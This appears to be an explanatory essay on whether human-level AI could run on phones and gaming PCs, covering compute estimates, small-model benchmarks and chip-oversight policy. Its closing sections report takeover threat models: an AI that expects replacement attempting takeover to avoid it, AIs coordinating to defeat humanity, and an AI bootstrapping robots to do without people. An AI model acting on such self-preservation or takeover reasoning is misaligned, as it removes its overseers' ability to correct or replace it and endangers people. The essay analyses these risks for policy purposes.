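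The gap between language models and people also shrinks in a fair comparison, where both can draw on earlier learning. A model that has already trained on trillions of words can learn to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book. An adult student of the language also starts with what they learned in childhood.

The remaining possibility is size. The brain has nearly 600 times as many synapses as GPT-3 had parameters, and larger networks learn more from each piece of data than smaller ones. The brain may therefore be a very large network that learns from very little data.

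A rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, after a DeepMind model from 2022, shows how little. For a given amount of computation, the best language models get about 20 words of training text per parameter, counting each token as a word. If each synapse were a parameter:

10^14 parameters × 20 words ≈ 2 × 10^15 words

That would take about 18 million years at 3.5 words a second without a break. The researcher Carl Shulman similarly argues that people die long before their brains have learned all they could. This would explain why people use so much less computation for training, relative to running, than language models do.

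Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He believes the brain's capacity is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests. People also tend to plateau in a skill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have millions of years of useful learning left. And the cortex may learn so differently from language models that a rule about them doesn't apply to it.

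*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests why so much spare size might help. In experiments, small networks trained on simple arithmetic first memorised the examples and failed on new ones. Long afterwards, some of them began to get new ones right, apparently because they had reached a general method. The essay proposes that a vastly oversized network, trained with large and varying adjustments on a small, varied set of examples, could make this jump across many subjects at once. It would remember few details and understand more, much as people do. Hardly anyone has trained a language model with more than ten trillion parameters, so the proposal is still a guess.

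### Can anyone find the algorithm?

The fifth premise of the argument for AI on phones and PCs is that people, or AI systems working for them, can find the algorithms. Brains are good evidence that there are algorithms to find. The brain's method has an inherited part that takes up less than a gigabyte, and it turns twenty years of ordinary experience into an adult mind using 3.5 megawatt-hours.

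The brain is much weaker evidence about how long it will take to find a design for general intelligence. Evolution, the only search known to have succeeded, took hundreds of millions of years and, by Cotra's estimate, up to 10^41 FLOP. That is seventeen orders of magnitude more than her estimate for a human lifetime. Engineers have better ways to search and can study the brain itself, but nobody knows how much of that gap these advantages will close.

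Cheap experiments should help. One of Byrnes's readers estimated that renting the chips for 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025, and expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years. A full childhood's worth of computation would then cost about $60,000, and a university group could afford several failed experiments at that scale.

Developers could also get there by improving their current methods. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Astral Codex Ten reports that the true figure was about 3. If that continued for six years, developers could train a model as good as Grok 4 with about one childhood's computation. It may not continue, because progress is much slower on tasks where researchers have already made the easy gains. Grok 4 also falls short of a capable person, so developers would need to make models more capable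 as well as more efficient to train.

A company could do the search and the training once, in a data centre, and then distribute the result, so a phone's owner wouldn't have to do either. Byrnes's 2025 guess that a gaming card could also do the training is a much stronger claim. Training would have to take about a thousandth of PaLM's computation, or 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 could do in about a year, or in a month with lower-precision numbers. That is about a twenty-fifth of the computation in a childhood at Byrnes's own ceiling for the brain, so the method would have to match the brain's learning while using less computation.

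The explanation from size counts against that guess. If people learn from little data because their brains are so large, a machine that learns the same way would need a network of about that size during training, though developers could shrink it afterwards. At one byte per synapse, the network would fill the memory of more than 4,000 RTX 4090s. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also predicts that such training would consist of many steps that have to happen in order, so adding chips would barely speed it up. Byrnes instead expects programmers to split the work across chips and finish within weeks.

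## How capable are the AI models that run on phones and laptops now?

People can already download AI models and run them offline on a phone, laptop or gaming PC. These models show how much ability today's methods can fit into each device, and how quickly that amount is growing. They are weak evidence of what a brain-like algorithm would need, because they are ordinary language models.

### What a phone can run

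The most useful tests on phones are in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026). The company, which compares AI models, scored 41 versions of small models on using software tools, following exact instructions, recalling facts, answering graduate-level science questions and solving competition mathematics. Each version had to fit into 8 gigabytes with each parameter stored in 4 bits or fewer, and 33 of them ran on an iPhone 17 Pro.

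The table shows some of the best models. The time is how long the phone took to read a prompt of about 750 words and write about 190 words.

| Model | Parameters | Time | Average score out of 100 | Score with one minute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 8 s | 63 | 38 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 21 s | 63 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | over 25 s | 61 | 14 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8 billion, about 1 billion active at a time | 6 s | 58 | 47 |

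A one-minute limit reverses the ranking because the better models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Nanbeige4.2-3B writes 14 tokens a second, so it can write only about 850 in a minute and usually runs out of time before it finishes reasoning. The computation needed for an answer therefore depends heavily on how much a model writes. Qwen3.5 9B wrote 74.5 million tokens over the whole set of tests, while a Google model that scored within two points of it wrote 5.2 million.

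Liquid AI, which makes the LFM models, ran the speed tests. Artificial Analysis checked the method for those tests and scored the models. Even so, LFM2.5-2.6B shares first place largely because it declines to answer rather than give a wrong answer. Three models would rank above it on the other four measures.

Memory bandwidth is the main limit on speed. Google's *Blazing fast on-device GenAI with LiteRT-LM* describes software that eases this limit by using a second, much smaller model to predict the next few tokens. The main model can then check several predictions in one pass through its parameters, which saves a pass for each correct prediction.

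Phones also differ a lot in how fast they run the same model. In Beebom's *I Tested On-Device AI on Android and iPhone*, Google's small Gemma 4 E2B model generated 51 tokens a second on Apple's A19 Pro chip, 49 on Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, and 16 on MediaTek's Dimensity 9500.

### What a laptop or gaming PC can run

A graphics card has to hold a model's parameters, its working notes on the conversation so far, and some supporting software. In August 2025 Epoch AI worked out how large a model this allows. Parameters at 4-bit precision take about 0.54 bytes each, so:

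27 billion parameters × 0.54 bytes ≈ 14.6 gigabytes

The notes on an 8,000-token conversation take another 7 gigabytes and the software takes about 2, which fills an RTX 4090. The newer RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes and can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B is just small enough for the older card. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number (Willison, 2026). GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion, each scored 53. At the same precision as Qwen, their parameters alone would fill the memory of 17 and 39 RTX 4090s. Simon Willison, a programmer who also runs the Qwen model on his laptop, called it "truly astonishing".

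The best models are still well ahead of those that run on phones and laptops. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the index and GLM-5.2 scored 51 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). GLM-5.2's score had moved two points by August, so a one-point difference between models means very little.

A model may also perform worse on a home computer than the index suggests. Published scores often come from a model running at higher precision on a server, and the 4-bit version that fits on a gaming card may do worse. Long reasoning also takes memory. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would bring the working notes to about 16 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 would then have room for only about 11 billion parameters, unless the programmer compressed the notes.

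Laptops with enough memory can run the same models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. In May 2024 the best model scored 10 on the index, and two years later Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 on the same machine. Few people own a laptop with that much memory, but a 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would also fit in 32 gigabytes. With a memory bandwidth of 100 gigabytes a second, a 32-gigabyte laptop could write at most about seven tokens a second, which is enough for conversation but slow for a model that reasons at length.

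### How developers shrink a model

The most important method is distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs. The large model writes worked answers to a great many questions, and developers train the small one to predict that text. The small model therefore learns from better explanations than it could have produced itself, and the text is much tidier than ordinary web pages.

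In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent in September 2024 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version of the same size, trained on the outputs of its far larger R1 model, that scored 62 percent. Part of the gain came from the extra computing the newer model does on each question by writing out long reasoning, rather than from storing better knowledge in the same space.

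Developers also store each parameter less precisely. They take a small group of parameters, find the largest, and round all of them to evenly spaced steps. If the largest is 0.7, steps of 0.1 are enough, and 0.32 becomes 0.3. The file then stores only a 4-bit step number for each parameter and one scale for the group. The rounding errors are often harmless because each result is a sum of thousands of products, so the errors partly cancel. Rounding damages memorised facts more, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies showed.

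The last method is to use only part of the network at a time. A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into many blocks, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. That is why LFM2.5-8B-A1B answers so quickly on a phone. On servers, Artificial Analysis measured 135 to 148 tokens a second for a Qwen model that activates 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters, compared with 35 to 60 for Gemma 4 31B, which uses all of its parameters for each token.

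Mixture-of-experts models resemble the brain in leaving most of the network idle at any moment. This reduces computation and the amount of data read from memory, but the device still has to hold the whole network because the router may select any part of it. Epoch AI notes that such a model usually performs better than an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters, but worse than one with the same total number. It therefore suits a device with plenty of memory and little bandwidth, such as a laptop, better than a gaming card.

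### Open against closed, and small against large

People often confuse two gaps that have different causes. One is between open models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which people can use only through the developer's servers. The other is between models small enough to run on a home computer and models that need a data centre. Most of the best open models are too large to run on a home computer.

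In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the gap between open and closed models of any size. For each day since January, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which no closed model was clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated ability had to exceed that of the closed model it was catching up with. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months.

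The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking and other cyber skills, as of October 2026. The lag was about 7 months in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

Size was the subject of Epoch AI's 2025 study, which compared the best open models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. The lag depended on the measure:

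- 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index
- 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam covering many subjects
- 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond
- 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer

These figures include the gap between open and closed models, because the small models were open and the leading ones were closed. If open models of any size were about three months behind, being small added roughly another three to nine months. By August 2026 the part due to size looked smaller still, since Qwen 3.8 27B scored within a point of open models 28 and 63 times larger, but it scored eight points below the best closed model of June.

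### Do the scores overstate small models?

Test scores probably overstate how capable small models are, though nobody knows by how much. Developers who want attention for a small model have a strong reason to train it on the kinds of question that appear in well-known tests. Epoch AI warns that the real lag behind the leading models may therefore be somewhat longer than the scores indicate.

*How far behind are open models* measured how long open models took to match scores first reached by closed models, using about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can see, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The paper compares open and closed models rather than small and large ones, but developers of small models face the same temptation to train for the test.

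The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who keep their questions secret often run open models through outside companies, which sometimes set the models up badly. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one supposedly private benchmark, which could have raised the closed models' scores.

In Epoch AI's data, Tencent's small Hunyuan 4B model scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading data-centre model from October 2024. But it scored 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 77 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hunyuan 4B may reason well but store little factual knowledge, or its training may have suited one test better than the other. Either way, someone who saw only the first score would badly misjudge the model.

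### Where small models fall short

Small models store few facts. Among the phone models that Artificial Analysis tested, the highest score for factual recall was 15 percent, by a model with 9 billion parameters. A phone could look facts up in its storage or online, but a model that stores few facts may not detect when it needs to. The rate of avoiding made-up answers was 79 percent for LFM2.5-2.6B, 33 percent for Nanbeige4.2-3B and only 1 percent for one version of Qwen3.5 9B.

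Small models also fail at long tasks. Artificial Analysis excluded its tests of extended professional and programming work from its phone test set because small models score close to zero on them. A model can make a mistake at any step of a long task, and a phone has little room for the notes that would help it recover. Qwen3.5 9B hit the 16,000-token limit on 29 percent of its answers. Raising the limit to 64,000 would take more memory than a phone has, and writing that many tokens would take about twenty minutes at 55 a second.

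A 27-billion-parameter model on a PC does better but still needs supervision. A programmer who commented on *How far behind are open models* sometimes chooses one over a much stronger data-centre model because it "forces tight supervision", which keeps him familiar with his own code. It handles the boring work well, but it is still far from matching a capable person, which the premise says a home device could do.

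Data-centre models haven't clearly reached that standard either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Joules per token

A person speaks at about five tokens a second, so the brain's 20 watts come to 4 joules per token. A model's power in watts is its joules per token multiplied by its tokens per second.

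Thinking is harder to convert into tokens, but DeepSeek's R1 gives a rough guide. It uses 23,000 tokens per AIME question, so it would have to write about 32 tokens a second to finish each one in the twelve minutes that students get.

| System | Joules per token | Watts at speaking speed | Watts at 32 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's NorthPole cards, 3-billion-parameter model, many users | 0.024 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
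| Phone, Gemma 4 E2B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Phone, Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0.36 | 1.8 | 11 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 400-million-parameter model | 0.72 | 3.6 | 23 |
| Gaming PC with an RTX 4090, 27-billion-parameter model | 7 | 37 | 230 |

The NorthPole and Jetson rows use measured energy. The phone rows combine speeds measured in 2026 with an assumed draw of five watts. The PC row is calculated by assuming that the 500-watt machine reads all of the model's parameters once per token and uses no power between tokens. The Jetson ran its model at 16-bit precision, which partly explains why it used more energy than a phone running a larger model.

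A phone can produce fluent text at conversational speed on about a fortieth of the brain's power. A much more capable model on a gaming PC uses about twice the brain's power to produce text at the same speed, and more than ten times as much when it has to reason at length. These comparisons don't show whether machines think more efficiently than people, because none of these models can do everything a person does, and a person's brain does many other things while talking.

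Some estimates suggest that even very large models need little power per running copy. A forum commenter calculated that each copy of a model with 5 trillion parameters would use 6 to 12 watts at about human speed, and each copy of one with 30 trillion would use 30 to 60 watts. The commenter divided a data centre's power by the number of copies it could run at once, but acknowledged that the calculation was based on arithmetic operations, whereas the speed of generating text usually depends on something else.

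Reading the parameters also takes energy. At 4-bit precision, 5 trillion parameters take up 2.7 terabytes. If a program reads all of them for every token at 10 picojoules a byte, the reading alone takes 27 joules per token, or 135 watts at speaking speed. A server can read the parameters once to generate the next token for each of a hundred people, which cuts the power to 1.35 watts per person. Someone running the model alone at home would use the full 135 watts and would need 113 RTX 4090s just to hold the model, most of them idle at any moment.

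NorthPole's figure depends on sharing in the same way. Its sixteen cards can run about 5,700 conversations at once at speaking speed, and 0.12 watts is each conversation's share of the power. Someone who bought the cards for a single conversation would have to power all sixteen. An owner could instead run many copies of the model on different problems, but this makes sense only for work that divides into many parts.

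### How much does the trend support the premise?

Models of a fixed size are still improving, so today's algorithms are not yet mature. According to Epoch AI's data, the best models of around 30 billion parameters went from 36 percent on GPQA Diamond in June 2024 to 74 percent in July 2025. GPT-4 scored 31 percent in 2023, not much better than guessing, though Epoch AI lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters, 56 times as many as the model that scored 74 percent.

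Small open models continued to improve in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42 on its index in April, equal to a medium setting of OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Successors of the same size scored 46 in May and 52 in August, though small revisions to the index may account for some of the rise. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* now ranks Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen 3.8 27B highest among open models of 4 to 40 billion parameters on a newer index.

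These gains are evidence that early language models wasted most of their parameters, but they don't measure how fast the model size needed for a given level of ability is shrinking. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes the rise from 10 to about 47 on the index as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. As with IQ, though, a score twice as high doesn't mean twice the intelligence.

Falling prices are a poor measure too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but that drop reflects cheaper chips and competition between companies as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach the same ability falls to about a sixth each year, but this doesn't directly reduce the memory needed to run a model.

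Some of the progress also comes from doing more computation in data centres during training. Distillation needs a large teacher model, so small models improve partly because large ones do. Developers also train small models for much longer than they used to. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter has grown about threefold a year since 2022, and that recent open models used about 400 tokens per parameter, 20 times as much as the Chinchilla rule recommends. A person hears and reads far fewer words in a lifetime than the brain has synapses, so if synapses are like parameters, small models are becoming less like brains in this respect as they improve.

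This method must eventually stop working, because a parameter can hold only a few bits, and once a network has learned all it can, more text doesn't help. Nobody knows how close the small models are to that limit, and a 2026 forecast shows how hard it is to tell. In a talk, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and he called this conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). By August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B had nearly matched GLM-5.2 on the index while running on a smaller card. Either progress was far faster than an enthusiast expected, or the index misses much of what makes the larger model useful.

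The trend is therefore good evidence that better algorithms can move abilities from data centres to home computers, but much weaker evidence that they can move all of human intelligence there. If a data-centre system reached human level, the past lag suggests that a gaming PC might match it 6 to 12 months later. But that lag was measured mostly on exams and short-answer questions, and the abilities these test have turned out to fit well into small models. What small models lack most is the ability to work reliably for days, and there is little evidence so far about how small a model with that ability can be.

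## Would human-level AI on a single device be dangerous?

The small models that run on phones and PCs can't yet work reliably for days, but a program doesn't need that ability to do harm. Computer viruses have spread for decades without any intelligence. Most people have human-level intelligence and never do anything catastrophic with it. A system could therefore become dangerous well before it matched a capable person, or match one and do little damage.

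### Harm from narrow systems

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general models, but make an exception for some specialised models. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. An RTX 4090 at its standard speed could do that much arithmetic in two weeks. The researchers warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

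A tool like this is useful for only one kind of question. Someone still has to know what to ask it and then do the laboratory work, so it mostly helps people who already have many of the necessary skills, and hardware hardly limits those people.

The forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* looks for a computer so weak that no program on it could be a dangerous general intelligence. It rates the Commodore 64, a 1982 home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, as almost certainly safe, because even a list of the words a typical person knows wouldn't fit uncompressed. It rates any of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, which are about 2.4 trillion times faster, as almost certainly dangerous. Most computers fall somewhere between. The post puts the RTX 4090's speed in the "probably dangerous" range and leaves the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, undecided.

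### How much harm could one copy do?

If a gaming PC could run one AI system that matched a capable person at human speed, the system would do the work of roughly four full-time employees, because it could run all 8,760 hours in a year and an employee works about 2,000. Four hostile people with an internet connection can commit fraud or break into computers, but the world already has far more hostile people than that.

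The case for worrying about merely human-level AI depends on how many AIs there are. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with abilities similar to ours could still defeat us if they came to outnumber us, had more resources and coordinated. Software can multiply more easily than people can, because anyone with the file can start another copy on any machine that is powerful enough.

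One PC might also run more than one copy of the AI. If Byrnes is right that a good program needs only a hundredth of the brain's operations, an RTX 4090 can do enough arithmetic to run about eighty copies at human speed, though its memory might not keep up.

A human-level system would also have a wider range of skills than a single person. A capable person might be a good virologist or a good programmer, but a system that matched capable people across all intellectual work would be good at virology, programming and deceiving people. That would make it more dangerous than any one of the people it matched, even if it were no more intelligent than they are.

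### Byrnes's case that absolute ability matters

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that whether an AI could start a pandemic or destroy an ecosystem depends mainly on what it can do, and much less on whether more capable systems exist. He thinks one or a few systems that could do original science as well as von Neumann could probably arrange for a new deadly disease to be manufactured and released.

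This relies on his high standard for "human-level". The record of capable people who fall short of it is somewhat reassuring. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a huge scale, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed, and its worst attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killed more than a dozen people. A program on a PC would be further limited because it has no hands and would need to hire, deceive or persuade people to do the physical work.

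But the cult had only a few scientists, who could work on only a few things at a time. Many copies of a human-level system could check a plan for mistakes before anyone acted on it. Byrnes's conclusion follows fairly easily from his own standard for human-level AI, but much less easily if the standard is a capable person. In that case, it depends on how many copies are running and who is helping them.

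A system might also attempt a takeover that is likely to fail, and a failed attempt could still kill people. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that an AI that expects its developers to replace it may try despite a low chance of success, because it would otherwise face certain defeat. It might also try because it overestimates its abilities.

Byrnes gives another reason why the hardware matters. An AI with long-term goals has a motive to keep people alive if it needs them to run power stations and make chips. He imagines a world without people, containing one AI server, a solar panel and one robot that the AI controls remotely. The robot builds a second from salvaged car parts, the two build more, and their number keeps doubling. He says this basically wouldn't work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it. If each needed one GPU, the AI could do without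 people much sooner. The scenario still assumes that robots could make new parts and chips from scrap, which may be harder than running the AI.

### Would larger systems protect us?

Byrnes answers the objection that larger systems will always be ahead. On this view, if a gaming PC can run a human-level AI, a data centre can run something far more capable, and its owners could protect everybody else.

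Pilz and colleagues explain why a lead like this can last. More efficient training lets small developers reach abilities they previously couldn't afford, but it also lets the largest developers go further. The largest developers should therefore reach each dangerous ability first and have some time to prepare for it. For example, they could find and fix weaknesses in software before weaker models can exploit them.

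Byrnes replies that powerful people often fail to prevent preventable dangers. His example is gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more infectious or more deadly. He wants governments to ban it, but they haven't, despite their power and clever advisers. The owners of the most capable AIs might likewise fail to coordinate, find that attacking is easier than defending, or not try. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) adds that people might not trust a well-behaved AI enough to let it take the necessary defensive measures.

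The comparison with gain-of-function research is weaker than he suggests. Some scientists defend that research because they think it helps them prepare for pandemics, but hardly anyone would defend letting strangers start one, so governments would have a much stronger reason to act.

His point about attack and defence is harder to answer, because it varies by field. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people while the disease spreads. Pilz and colleagues say that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a slightly weaker predictor. A larger AI's lead therefore protects fairly well against hacking but poorly against disease.

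Data centres' lead over single devices can also disappear. Once a system is good enough for a task, more computing adds little, and smaller systems catch up. If causing a pandemic takes a fixed amount of skill, a data centre with ten times that skill has no advantage at causing one.

### Will the first systems need a data centre?

The other objection is that the first human-level systems will be so inefficient that they barely run on the world's largest clusters. By the time a gaming PC can run one, people will have had AI helpers for a while and can ask them what to do.

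Byrnes answers that researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a startup or a university group might well find the new method. They would probably get it working on the machines they had before asking for a data centre. He also thinks we should still think now about what happens afterwards, even if AI may be able to help.

Byrnes's first answer assumes that small groups can test the decisive idea. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the US and China agree to slow AI development, one commenter says that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, but gives no source. If that figure is roughly right, small groups will fall behind and the objection is sound. Recent progress has come mostly from large companies, which also supports the objection, but only weakly, because Byrnes expects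 a different kind of AI from today's models.

Even if the objection is right, it only means there would be some time to prepare. Small models have matched the exam scores of leading models within about 6 to 12 months. That may be long enough to fix a lot of software, but building vaccine factories and negotiating treaties usually takes longer.

### How many machines would somebody have to watch?

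Byrnes thinks only extraordinary measures, such as totalitarian surveillance, could control AI that runs on gaming PCs. In January 2023, about three months after the RTX 4090 went on sale, he reported that people had apparently bought 130,000 of them, mostly for gaming PCs. The number must be much larger now, but Nvidia doesn't publish sales for each card. The table shows how much depends on how many cards one copy of a human-level system would need.

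| RTX 4090s needed for one copy | Copies that 130,000 cards could run | Power for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130,000 | 500 W |
| 100 | 1,300 | 50 kW |
| 1,000 | 130 | 500 kW |

Even those lower counts are too high in practice, because the owners would have to gather their cards in one place. Cards in different homes can exchange data only over the internet, which is far too slow for most such work.

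Human-level AI would be fairly easy to oversee if it needed 1,000 GPUs. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips cost about $40,000 each, so 1,000 of them would cost about $40 million, and they would draw more power than 500 average American homes. Inspectors could look for the purchase, the building or the electricity use. Oversight would be hard if the system could run on a phone. Manufacturers ship more than a billion smartphones a year, so if only one in a hundred could run it, the public would get more than ten million capable devices annually.

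In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that limits on AI needn't involve watching homes. He defends the plan in *AI 2040*, under which chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, but nobody would need a licence for a laptop. He compares this to US regulation of Xanax, an anxiety drug, which hasn't turned the country into a police state. By the plan's estimate, training one leading model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

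Alexander and Byrnes assume different kinds of AI. The plan's estimate applies to present methods, which need enormous amounts of training. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that once the new method is known, tens of thousands of people and groups could train a superintelligence from scratch, and that knowing where the giant data centres are would help only marginally. A commenter on *AI 2040* cited him when arguing that governments should also restrict what AI researchers publish. Someone replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

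Even if training a human-level system remains expensive, running one may not be. Byrnes expects the parameters of any such system to leak eventually, after which people could adapt it on modest hardware, and chip inspections can't undo a leak. AI chips are also harder to separate from consumer chips when the task is running a system rather than training one, since an RTX 4090 does standard arithmetic about as fast as an H100. The H100's main advantages are its larger, faster memory and its links to other chips.

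Laws based on training compute have a similar gap. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier AI law starts at 10^26. By Byrnes's upper estimate, a human brain performs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP during childhood, so a system that learned with that much computation would fall below both thresholds.

A stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. A training run that used as much computation as a brain performs during childhood would need approval, but one that used Byrnes's 2025 guess of about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP would not. Verification relies on leading developers needing thousands of specialised chips, so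 the agreement would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms.

The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* describes how, if nobody acts early, enforcement must become more invasive yet works less well as training gets cheaper and more people can do it. Governments could reduce the need for such enforcement by monitoring what an attacker would have to buy. A person with a plan for a virus still needs DNA and equipment, and far fewer companies sell those than sell computers.

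### What the evidence from 2026 covers

Most of the evidence about dangerous abilities in 2026 comes from models in data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because it feared people would use the model for hacking and terrorism. The government lifted the ban after Anthropic promised more safeguards. Anthropic decided on its own to withhold another model, Mythos, from the public. These decisions show that officials and developers took the danger seriously, but don't measure how much harm either model could do.

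Evidence about the dangers of models that fit on one device is mostly indirect. These models do well on exams but badly on long tasks, and a serious cyberattack or weapons project is a long task. They probably help more with short jobs, such as writing convincing scam messages, than with causing catastrophes.

A less capable model on a home PC can still be harder to control than a better one on a server, because no company can see or refuse its user's requests. Before a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account over scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed whether to tell the authorities, and the company decided not to. The monitoring failed to prevent the attack, but if the attacker had run a model on a gaming PC, nobody at a company would have seen the messages.
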